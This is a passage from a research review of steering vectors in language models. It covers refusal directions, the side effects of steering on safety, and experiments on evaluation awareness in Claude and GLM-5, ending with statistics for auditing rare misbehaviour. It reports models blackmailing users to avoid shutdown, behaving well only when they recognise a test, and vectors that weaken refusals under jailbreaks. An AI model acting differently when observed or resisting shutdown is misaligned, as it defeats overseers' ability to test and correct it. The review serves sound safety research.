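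Cheng and colleagues' circuits also describe how steering spreads through a model, which may differ from how the model refuses without it. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) covers the layers before the steering point, which they left out. It reports that steering the outputs of a subset of components in those layers reproduces the effect of steering the residual stream. This result comes closer to explaining how a model builds its own refusal signal.

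### Refusal or perceived harm

The tokens that Cheng and colleagues recovered from the attention heads concern harm as well as refusal. This is unsurprising, because the averaged vector comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, which differ in both respects. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) extracted separate directions for compliance and perceived harmfulness, and their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Steering against compliance or towards perceived harm could make a model refuse, so a refusal rate would not distinguish the two vectors.

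The researchers then changed the task by giving the model a harmful request and asking it to help decide whether the request could cause harm. Steering against compliance produced "I cannot assist", while steering against perceived harm made the model answer that the request was safe. The first vector affected whether the model would do the task, and the second affected its judgement of harm. A further check would be to steer towards perceived harm on a harmless request and see whether the model calls it harmful or declines to classify it.

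When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its decision to refuse also depends partly on the text it has already written. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering a reasoning model towards compliance works less well if the researchers keep its original written reasoning in place. Compliant reasoning copied from a steered run also influences the answer when the steering is off. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly uses steering to test whether a refusal direction is relevant, and does not claim that steering establishes causal mediation.

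### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

A steering vector that detects a concept well may not promote that concept when added to a model's activations. It could even suppress it, just as fire engines are a good sign of a fire but help put it out. Researchers often choose a vector because it detects the concept well. For example, they check that activations from truthful text lie further along the vector than activations from untruthful text, and expect that adding the vector will make the model more truthful.

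In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors that detected a concept well but suppressed it when added. They worked with the outputs of individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, and with five concepts, including refusal and truthfulness. They found three such vectors for every combination of model and concept, 45 in all. One vector in Qwen detected wealth-seeking almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97, but the model's answers became less wealth-seeking as the researchers added more of it.

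Torop and colleagues searched for the strongest cases, so 45 is not an estimate of how common these vectors are. They selected the vectors on one set of questions and tested them on another, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

They then looked at later heads that also detect the concept. For a later head with activation b and concept vector μ, they calculated

response = average of (b steered − b unsteered)·μ / standard deviation of b·μ

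A positive response means that steering makes the later head's activation look as if the concept were present. Responses were mostly positive for ordinary vectors and mostly negative for inverted ones. The average response, measured before the model generated any text, correctly classified 81% of the 90 vectors as ordinary or inverted. Torop and colleagues treat this as a way to diagnose inverted vectors, not to explain why they exist. Reversing the vectors with negative responses improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 tests.

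Even when a vector has the expected sign, the best direction for detection usually isn't the best one for control. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

where Δ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how much activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to classification, and a very large λ gives Δ itself.

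A two-dimensional example shows why classifying and steering can require different directions. Suppose the average activations for truthful and untruthful text differ by one unit on each of two axes, but the variance within each group is 1 on the first axis and 9 on the second. A good classifier gives the second axis only a ninth of the weight it gives the first. Steering, however, has to move an activation equally far along both axes to take it from the untruthful average to the truthful one.

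Stronger steering usually has larger effects of every kind, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best lay at least as far toward Δ as the direction that probed best. They tested truthfulness and sentiment, not refusal, but their finding fits the success of the usual refusal vector, which is a difference between averages.

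### Vectors that favour the likelier answer

A more radical objection is that vectors of this kind may not represent the intended concept at all. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that many directions labelled "correct" or "safe" instead track how likely the model is to give an answer. They call the set of all texts that lead to the same answer an answer basin. Its mass, m(a), is the total probability that the model gives answer a, in any wording.

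Models often assign higher probability to correct answers, so a probe trained to find correct answers could be detecting likelihood instead. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which one the model preferred. On a set of school science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78% of the time. A probe trained on pairs with large differences in mass, not limited to wrong answers, reached 79%. Choosing the answer whose text had the highest average log-probability was right only 50% of the time.

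For steering, the hypothesis predicts that adding such a vector widens whatever gap already exists. If m(a) is greater than m(b) before steering, then

log( m′(a) / m′(b) ) > log( m(a) / m(b) ),

where m′ is the mass afterwards. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, steering might change them to 70% and 30%, whichever answer is right.

Yu and colleagues tested steering in Gemma-3-4B with a single vector for each of two datasets, one on social bias and one on safety. They built each vector by subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for correct ones. Steering gave the larger boost to whichever answer was already more likely, even when that answer was wrong. A developer who steered towards safe answers could therefore see a better average while the model favoured unsafe answers more strongly where it already preferred them, which are the cases that most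 need correcting.

This reversal appeared in one small model that had not been trained to follow instructions, on questions with a fixed list of answers. It doesn't seem to extend to the refusal vector. Before steering, Gemma 2 2B answered 99% of Cheng and colleagues' harmless prompts, but adding the vector made it refuse all of them. A vector that only strengthened existing preferences could not have done that. The results may differ because Cheng and colleagues built their vector by comparing kinds of request, while Yu and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

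Even when a steering vector promotes its intended behaviour, the size of its effect can depend on what the model was already inclined to do. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying that they did not know. This raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that they repeated almost every time.

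### Predicting which vectors will work

Researchers could do much less testing if they could tell from the activations whether a steering vector will work. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested the obvious measure, the distance between activations for examples with and without the behaviour. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing to deception and impersonating Marie Curie, this distance had almost no correlation with steering success (r = −0.045). The 95% interval, about −0.32 to 0.24, excludes a strong positive relationship.

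Two other studies found a clear relationship. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the individual pairs of examples differed in similar directions, and when the two groups overlapped less along the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used 38 datasets and six models, and calculated

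signal-to-noise ratio = ‖Δ‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

Its correlation with steering success was 0.76, and it remained 0.74 after they allowed for differences between datasets or between layers.

The studies measured separation and steering success differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai divided the separation by the spread of the examples, so a large gap between two very scattered groups gets a low score. Bas and Novak did not, and their paper describes separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the examples express the trait. Bhattarai and Alhanai, like Braun, measured success by how steering shifts the choice between two given answers. Bas and Novak had a judge score free text for the trait, and used the score after steering rather than the increase over the unsteered model, so a behaviour the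 model already shows could score well even if the vector did nothing.

Part of the 0.76 may also come from the length of the vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai defined success as the change in the model's preference per unit of steering strength. Unless the vectors were first scaled to the same length, a longer vector pushes harder per unit, and ‖Δ‖² is also the numerator of their ratio. Yu and colleagues found that scaling their vectors to the same length removed much of the difference in steering strength. Separation looks like a reasonable guide to which behaviours are worth trying in a multiple-choice test, but the inverted vectors show that even excellent separation doesn't guarantee that a vector will push in the intended direction.

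### Why unrelated vectors change refusals

Steering a model towards one trait can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. Qwen2.5-14B normally gave unsafe answers to 4% of harmful prompts. Steering it towards self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. Other vectors, including one for coordinating with other AI systems, made models safer.

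The geometry of the vectors might explain this pattern, which the names of the traits do not. If a vector of length 10 has a cosine similarity of −0.3 with the refusal direction, adding it moves every activation 3 units against that direction, whatever else the vector does. Li and colleagues calculated this similarity for each vector and compared it with the vector's effect on a jailbreak that dictates the opening of the answer. Similarity to the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B.

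Li and colleagues then removed the overlap. From each steering vector v they subtracted its component along the refusal direction r, which has length 1:

v_new = v − (v·r)·r

If the overlap caused the side effects, the new vectors should barely change refusals. But the average change in unsafe answers shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-14B under the same jailbreak, it shrank from 20.6 points to 17.4.

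The 85% describes how well overlap predicts which vectors do more damage than others, but the proposed mechanism explains only about a fifth of the damage itself, measured by how much disappears when the overlap is ablated. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, of which they removed only one, and that later layers may rebuild the part they removed. If vectors that overlap with the removed direction also tend to overlap with the others, one similarity score could predict the damage well while directly accounting for little of it. Removing several refusal directions at once would test this.

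Even steering vectors made only from harmless material can weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model to be more compliant or to follow formatting instructions moves its activations on harmful prompts towards those on harmless ones. The steering also makes the model more likely to open with an agreeable phrase, which the rest of the answer tends to follow.

### Tests of specificity

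Efficacy tests measure whether steering changes the target behaviour, while specificity tests measure whether it leaves other behaviour unchanged. A vector can pass efficacy tests but fail specificity tests. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), amplifying one feature made Phi-3 Mini refuse more unsafe prompts, including jailbreaks, but reduced its performance on unrelated tasks.

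*From Stories to Features* (2026) compares five directions for safety concepts with three random directions, which serve as a control, on harmful prompts that contain a jailbreak. In one set of results, the average harm score under random steering alone ranged from 0.38 to 0.53. The researchers also steered a model on 100 harmless prompts to check for false refusals.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated skills stay intact. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays intact, and robust specificity means that it does so even under unusual conditions such as a jailbreak. They tested vectors meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

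One of their five methods takes a direction for these false refusals, removes its overlap with the direction for justified refusals, and ablates the remainder from the model's activations. Li and colleagues tried a similar remedy. Each cell below gives the values before and after steering.

| Model | Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
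|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 100% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52% → 87% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 92% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35% → 55% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

Accuracy on MMLU changed by at most two points. The last column shows that the methods did not reliably separate false refusals from justified ones, though a developer who read only the first three columns would conclude that they did. Safety under jailbreaks fell for all five methods in all four models.

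To find the reason, Goyal and Daumé plotted the model's activations along the two directions of greatest variation. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests that look harmless would then also make it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. This explanation still needs a causal test, because a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the activation. Developers could tune a vector on known jailbreaks, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the protection may not carry over to new ones.

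## Steering a model's awareness of being tested

Developers use refusal vectors to change what a model does, and they also use steering to find out why a model did well on a safety test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. Suppose a newer model never blackmails anyone in this scenario. Training may have given it a general tendency not to blackmail, or it may hold back only when a prompt looks like a test. The blackmail rate is zero either way, but in the second case the model might still blackmail someone after release.

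Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness, a term that doesn't imply consciousness. They usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions testing in its written reasoning, which can miss a lot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked two versions of Anthropic's model Claude after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5, but mentioned testing unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0%. Counting only the mentions would make the newer model look less aware. However, the question itself may prompt a model to recognise a test, so the 45.5% figure doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 recognised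 one during the interaction.

Internal measurements can detect that a model is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B could tell test prompts from deployment prompts, and classified existing safety evaluations as tests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate activations into text, and found unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. But in one test in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a learned probe for awareness did about as poorly as a random direction. Even a good probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information, so researchers have turned to steering.

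### Inhibiting evaluation awareness in Claude

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition should make it behave worse.

Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how the company looked for internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, then steered against some of them. It also steered with vectors made from contrasting prompts. The model mentioned testing less often, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often. When Anthropic repeated this on Opus 4.5, mentions of testing again fell, but misbehaviour hardly changed. The company had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling its own tests for misbehaviour. This may explain the difference, although the two models differ in many other ways.

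Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes the method in more detail. Researchers made four vectors from contrasting prompts, each pointing towards evaluation:

- an average over many pairs of system prompts about evaluation
- the same pairs followed by an ordinary user message, with activations taken at the last token
- a contrast between an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and one simply having a conversation
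- a contrast between a fictional scenario and a real one.

They then subtracted each vector at every layer while the model ran. If v_ℓ is the vector for layer ℓ and m is the middle layer, the steered activation is

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ − 0.1·c·v_ℓ, with c = (average ‖h_m‖) / ‖v_m‖.

At the middle layer, the change is a tenth as long as a typical activation, which was roughly the strongest steering that kept garbled output negligible. As controls, the researchers used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. The card calls these controls random, but they come from real sentences, unlike the random vectors in most of the experiments on refusal and preventative steering.

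In automated audits, where another model plays the user and tries to elicit misbehaviour, steering with the vector that contrasts testing with conversation made Opus 4.6 mention testing less and misbehave moderately more. The steered model misbehaved more often than the unsteered Opus 4.5 but less often than the unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The increase was mainly in cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects on mentions of testing and on misbehaviour. Steering had little effect on the other tests, which covered blackmail, deception, flattery and knowledge of biology.

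Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than the tests indicate. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, steering removes a safeguard that would still work after release, because a user who asks for help with an obvious fraud looks suspicious in real use as well as in a test.

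Subtracting the vector may also have changed something other than awareness. It moves the model away from "testing" and towards "having a conversation with a user", which could make the model more obliging. This is a serious possibility because the misbehaviour that increased was mostly a kind of obedience. The three weaker vectors don't rule it out, since they also reduced mentions of testing less and may have had weaker effects overall.

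### Book-shelf vectors and blackmail in GLM-5

The controls were supposed to detect effects that had nothing to do with evaluation. AISI's Model Transparency Team examined that assumption by repeating the experiment on the open-weight model GLM-5. Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes the design and main results but doesn't give exact rates.

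The team used the blackmail scenario and steered at every layer, as Anthropic had. They also tested the steered model on mathematics and calling software functions, to check that steering had not broken it. One control vector, made from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf", changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector made from prompts about evaluation. GLM-5 typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it never did and often wrote that it was in an evaluation.

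So the book vector may have affected blackmail by changing evaluation awareness. In that case, awareness does reduce blackmail, and the book vector is a bad control because it changes what a control should leave unchanged. But it may equally have affected blackmail in some other way and changed mentions of testing as a side effect. We can't distinguish these explanations from the two rates alone.

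Other results fit less well with a simple link between awareness and good behaviour. Some effects reversed as the steering grew stronger. One vector reduced mentions of testing, but it also reduced misbehaviour in the responses that didn't mention testing. If awareness were the main thing preventing misbehaviour, suppressing awareness should have increased misbehaviour.

Smith reports that the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detect real differences between behaviour in tests and elsewhere, but wants more evidence before anyone bases safety claims on them. The team also tried vectors that change the purpose the model attributes to a test, such as measuring safety or capability. In preliminary results, these were at least as effective as the vectors meant to hide the test.

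The GLM-5 result doesn't contradict the Opus 4.6 card, where the controls did little. But it suggests that the effects of unrelated vectors vary widely, in which case a handful of controls is too few. If a vector's meaning made no difference and every vector's effect were drawn from the same distribution, one targeted vector tested against four controls would still have the largest effect a fifth of the time. It would take 19 controls to reduce that chance to 5%. Testing more targeted vectors raises the chance, so with four targeted vectors and six controls, a targeted vector would have the largest effect 40% of the time. The size of the gap between targeted and control vectors also matters, and Anthropic describes the gap for Opus 4.6 as substantial.

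### What different control vectors test

Random directions appeared to have much less effect in the work on refusal and preventative steering. Harm scores for the three random directions in *From Stories to Features* stayed within a fairly narrow range, and Grant and colleagues' random vector did not stop a model from becoming evil.

Geometry explains part of this. If each entry of a random vector is drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the vector's cosine similarity with any chosen direction is typically about 1/√d in size, where d is the number of dimensions. When d is 4,000, this is about 0.016, so adding a random vector of length 10 typically moves an activation only about 0.16 units along the refusal direction. A vector made from two real sentences is the difference between two activations that the model actually produces, so it is more likely to lie along directions that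 later layers respond to, even if the sentences are about books.

| Control | What it has in common with the targeted vector | What a small effect helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian vector, any length | The place where researchers add it | Any disturbance at all changes the behaviour |
| Gaussian vector, same length | Place and length | Any push of this size changes the behaviour |
| Unrelated sentence pair, same length | Place, length and an origin in real activations | Any difference between two prompts changes the behaviour |
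| Closely related sentence pair, same length | All of these, and part of the meaning | The shared part of the meaning changes the behaviour |

The length of random control vectors deserves more attention than it often gets. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) uses two random baselines, one with vectors of length 1 and one with vectors as long as the real ones. If the real vectors have length 10, the first baseline is a tenth as strong and could look harmless just because it is small. In the fairer, length-matched comparison, the real vectors scored 65.9 on multilingual maths problems and the random ones scored 62.4. The paper also notes that a search over layers and strengths can partly adapt even a random direction to a task. A control that gets no such search is therefore at a disadvantage against a targeted vector that does.

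Matching the length can cause a problem when a control comes from a single pair. The two sentences about the book differ by one word, so their activations may be very similar. Scaling a small difference up to a standard length also magnifies whatever is accidental in it. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem because accidental differences tend to cancel. If these differences are independent, averaging 100 pairs leaves them about a tenth as large. Anthropic's first two vectors were averages, but the one that affected Opus 4.6 came from a single pair, so the fairest controls for it would be many vectors that each come from a different single pair.

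The effect of a control also depends on the test. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B that contrasts grading by a script with grading by a human. Steering towards the script made the model more likely to let someone die in one scenario and to leak secrets in another. A reader of the post repeated these tests with a Gaussian control of the same length:

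| Test | Grader vector, −0.3 / +0.3 | Gaussian control, −0.3 / +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal action | 14% / 84% | 54% / 36% |
| Leaking secrets | 34% / 92% | 94% / 48% |
| Accuracy on questions about common misconceptions | 88.1% / 79.6% | 85.3% / 85.7% |

The random vector hardly changed accuracy on the questions, but it changed leaking by 46 percentage points. At a strength of 0.1, where the reader considered the scenarios reliable, the two vectors still each changed leaking by 16 points between their negative and positive settings, in opposite directions. All the scenario rates are even percentages, which is consistent with 50 runs each. With that many runs, a 16-point difference could be noise, but a 46-point difference is too large to be explained that way.

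This suggests that scenarios like blackmail are unusually easy to disturb. The model writes a long chain of reasoning before it acts, and a small change early on can lead it to a different decision, whereas a refusal often depends on the first few words of the response. If this is right, finding that a random control did little in a refusal test is no evidence that it would do little in a blackmail scenario, so researchers need to rerun the controls for each test.

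Controls with related meanings can show which part of a contrast matters. In the sentences about grading, the script checks for a correct answer and the human judges overall quality, so the sentences differ in both who grades and what the grader rewards. The reader separated these differences by making all four combinations, such as a human who checks only for correctness. At a strength of 0.3, the part about correctness moved leaking from 38% to 92%, while the part about who grades moved it only from 82% to 90%. The part about who grades had the larger effect on a measure of gaming the grader. The post also compared a human grader with no mention of a grader, and in that comparison steering away from the human no longer increased the harmful actions. Similar comparisons for Opus 4.6 could separate "this is a test" from "this conversation is simulated".

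A steering vector's effect can also depend on its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they may be rare among vectors made from contrasting prompts. Still, they show that one direction need not represent one concept, and they make the reversals in GLM-5 less surprising. Conversely, Braun found that vectors made from different wordings of the same prompts point in distinct directions but steer about equally well. Testing both the targeted vector and the controls at several strengths would give more information than testing them at only one.

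### Models with a known response to tests

No one knows how Claude or GLM-5 would have behaved if the scenario had been real, so researchers can't check whether steering revealed that behaviour. They can check this in a model organism, a model they trained to have a particular trait.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluation but not during deployment. They first trained it further on documents that describe it as behaving this way and describe a certain cue as a sure sign of a test. They then trained it to write type hints in evaluation settings. The resulting model wrote them more often in evaluations than in deployment. Steering made it act as if deployed even when the cue was present.

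The team made the steering vector from the original model, before this training. A vector from the trained model might have contained a direct instruction to stop writing type hints, and it would have worked without affecting awareness. The original model had no such habit, so the result is better evidence that a general contrast between testing and deployment can change behaviour that depends on that distinction. A book-shelf vector would be a valuable control too, because researchers already know which behaviour belongs to deployment. If it also removed the type hints, the targeted vector's success would be much weaker evidence.

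This organism relies on a cue that researchers taught it. Donnelly and colleagues wanted one that recognises tests from the same signs an ordinary model uses, without showing that awareness in its reasoning. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models, the X100 series, that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep adding the symbol to its answers without mentioning tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

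The symbol labels each response. The next table shows how often it appeared when the system prompt identified the model as an X100, and how statements and steering changed that rate.

| Prompts | No addition | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
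| BBH, reasoning problems | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| WildChat, real user requests | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

Steering changed the rate in the expected direction in most cases, but a plain statement usually changed it more. On MMLU, where the model almost always produced the symbol, the symbol still appeared in nine out of ten answers after steering towards deployment. Steering can therefore fail where recognition is strongest. If trying to suppress awareness doesn't change a model's behaviour, as in most of the tests on Opus 4.6, the vector may not have suppressed enough of it.

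The wording of the contrast also mattered. Telling the model that it was deployed lowered the rate on MMLU only to 98.3%, while telling it that this was not an evaluation lowered it to 0.1%. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so the first statement doesn't contradict what the questions suggest. Many steering vectors contrast evaluation with deployment and may have the same weakness.

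Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether internal measurements could predict the symbol before it appeared. They built every method from the original Qwen, so none had access to the symbol's new meaning. The direction they used for steering was nearly useless for detection. Measured just before the model began to reason, this direction separated answers with and without the symbol with an AUROC of 0.48 on WildChat. It reached 0.93 on BBH, but the first word of a BBH prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97, so a method could score well there without detecting awareness. As with the inverted vectors for refusal and truthfulness, good performance on either steering or detection did not imply good performance on the other.

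Other methods did somewhat better. Across four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66, and a model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. A variant of the logit lens that accounts for the average effect of later layers reached 0.72. This variant scored 0.82 on WildChat but only 0.52 on a set of prompts designed to trigger awareness. These scores are too uneven for an auditor to tell whether a particular response came from a model that had recognised a test.

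The symbol is an imperfect label. It was more common on prompts where the original Qwen remarked on a test-like question (rank correlation 0.42), but not where Qwen remarked on an evaluator's hidden purpose (−0.09). In the blackmail scenario and others like it, the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of answers, even when the prompt explicitly described the scenario as an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this low rate to differences between these scenarios and the training prompts. Results from this organism therefore can't show what steering does in scenarios like those where the GLM-5 controls went wrong. An organism trained on such scenarios would allow a more direct test.

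### Making the test harder to recognise

Researchers can also avoid steering by changing the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in blackmail-type scenarios depends more on whether the task is plausible than on realistic detail. Removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated tasks that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. This approach adds no steering vector, so researchers don't have to control for a vector's side effects. But a more realistic prompt may also change the apparent stakes, and a model that can't tell two sets of transcripts apart when asked may still respond to some difference between them.

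## What behavioural experiments can show on their own

Changing a prompt, unlike patching or steering, requires no access to a model's internals, so it is the only option for many outside auditors. The resulting behavioural rates can be evidence about mechanisms, but they favour one explanation over another only if the two explanations predict different rates.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another:

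likelihood ratio = P(result | first explanation) / P(result | second explanation)

To update on a result, an auditor multiplies the earlier odds on the first explanation by this ratio. If n independent trials produce no cases, the ratio is ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₂))ⁿ, where q₁ and q₂ are the rates that the two explanations predict. If the rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. In the bank example, therefore, no number of questions could distinguish the model that had lost the clients' home towns from the one that hid them.

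Removal and conditionalisation do predict different rates, but mainly when the prompt contains a cue. Suppose a developer has treated a model that became misaligned after training on insecure code. The treatment may have removed the misalignment or left it tied to coding prompts. If it removed the misalignment, assume that a judge still marks 0.1% of answers as misaligned under any prompt. For conditionalisation, the results of Dubiński and colleagues for GPT-4o suggest rates of up to 0.4% on ordinary prompts and 22.3% under a system prompt that asks for a Python string. With independent trials, the calculation is:

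| Test and result | Probability if removed | Probability if conditional | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary prompts, no cases | 82% | 45% | 1.8 to 1 for removal |
| 20 prompts with the cue, no cases | 98% | 0.6% | about 150 to 1 for removal |
| 20 prompts with the cue, 4 cases | 5 in a billion | 21% | about 44 million to 1 for conditionalisation |

An auditor would need about 1,700 clean answers to ordinary prompts to match the evidence from 20 clean answers with the cue. Even that figure assumes the conditional model misbehaves four times as often as the repaired one on ordinary prompts. If both models misbehaved on 0.1% of ordinary prompts, no number of those prompts would be enough.

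The last ratio is so large partly because the assumed rate after removal is so low. With a rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, it would be about 5,000 to 1, which is still enough to decide between these two explanations. As with inoculated models, the auditor should also try the coding prompt on the original model. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with this prompt. A clean result with the cue is evidence only against misalignment tied to that cue.

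Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Testers using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to get equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign succeeded against safe models 85% of the time instead of 10%, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one.

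Testers therefore need to know both success rates. They can measure the first on a positive control, a model known to have the problem. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

### How much a count can support

Suppose an auditor finds no misaligned answers in 200 independent trials. The 95% upper bound on the true rate, p, is then given by

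(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.5%.

If a model produces no cases of a behaviour during testing, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A model with a higher rate would produce at least one case more than 95% of the time.

A bound of 1.5% shows that an intervention greatly reduced a 20% rate, but it can't rule out rare misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. An auditor who knew to use that prompt and ran 200 independent trials would have a 44% chance of seeing no misaligned answers. The auditor would need about 730 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

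A single case can also be misleading. Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% in a test of 520 prompts. Finding only one harmful answer favours the lower rate by almost 7 to 1, because a rate of 1% would produce about five on average.

All these calculations treat each answer as an independent draw, but answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If researchers collect n answers in total, with m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, then

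effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ).

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set provided only about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, and the published confidence intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects still held when the researchers compared the models prompt by prompt.

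Correlation is a bigger problem when there are few prompts. With the same correlation, the 800 answers to eight questions in the usual test for emergent misalignment would give only as much information as about 45 independent answers, and sampling more answers to the same questions could not raise that number above 47. In the extreme case, where a model either always or never misbehaves on a given question, 800 clean answers give only as much evidence about new questions as eight independent answers, and the upper bound is 31%. The misalignment that remained after the 10,000 harmless examples was concentrated in two of the eight questions.

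If the claim is only about those eight questions, the 800 answers do count as 800 draws. For broader claims, the prompt is the better unit to count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts each prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, which reduced one set of 195 measurements to 75 units.

Repeated sampling is still useful for finding failures that a single answer would miss. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave a model the same prompts 100 times each. About 5.5% of answers were failures even at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, compared with 7.6% at temperature 1. But researchers have to report failures per prompt and failures per answer separately. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful output on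 four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, so a reader can't work out what share of the answers was harmful.

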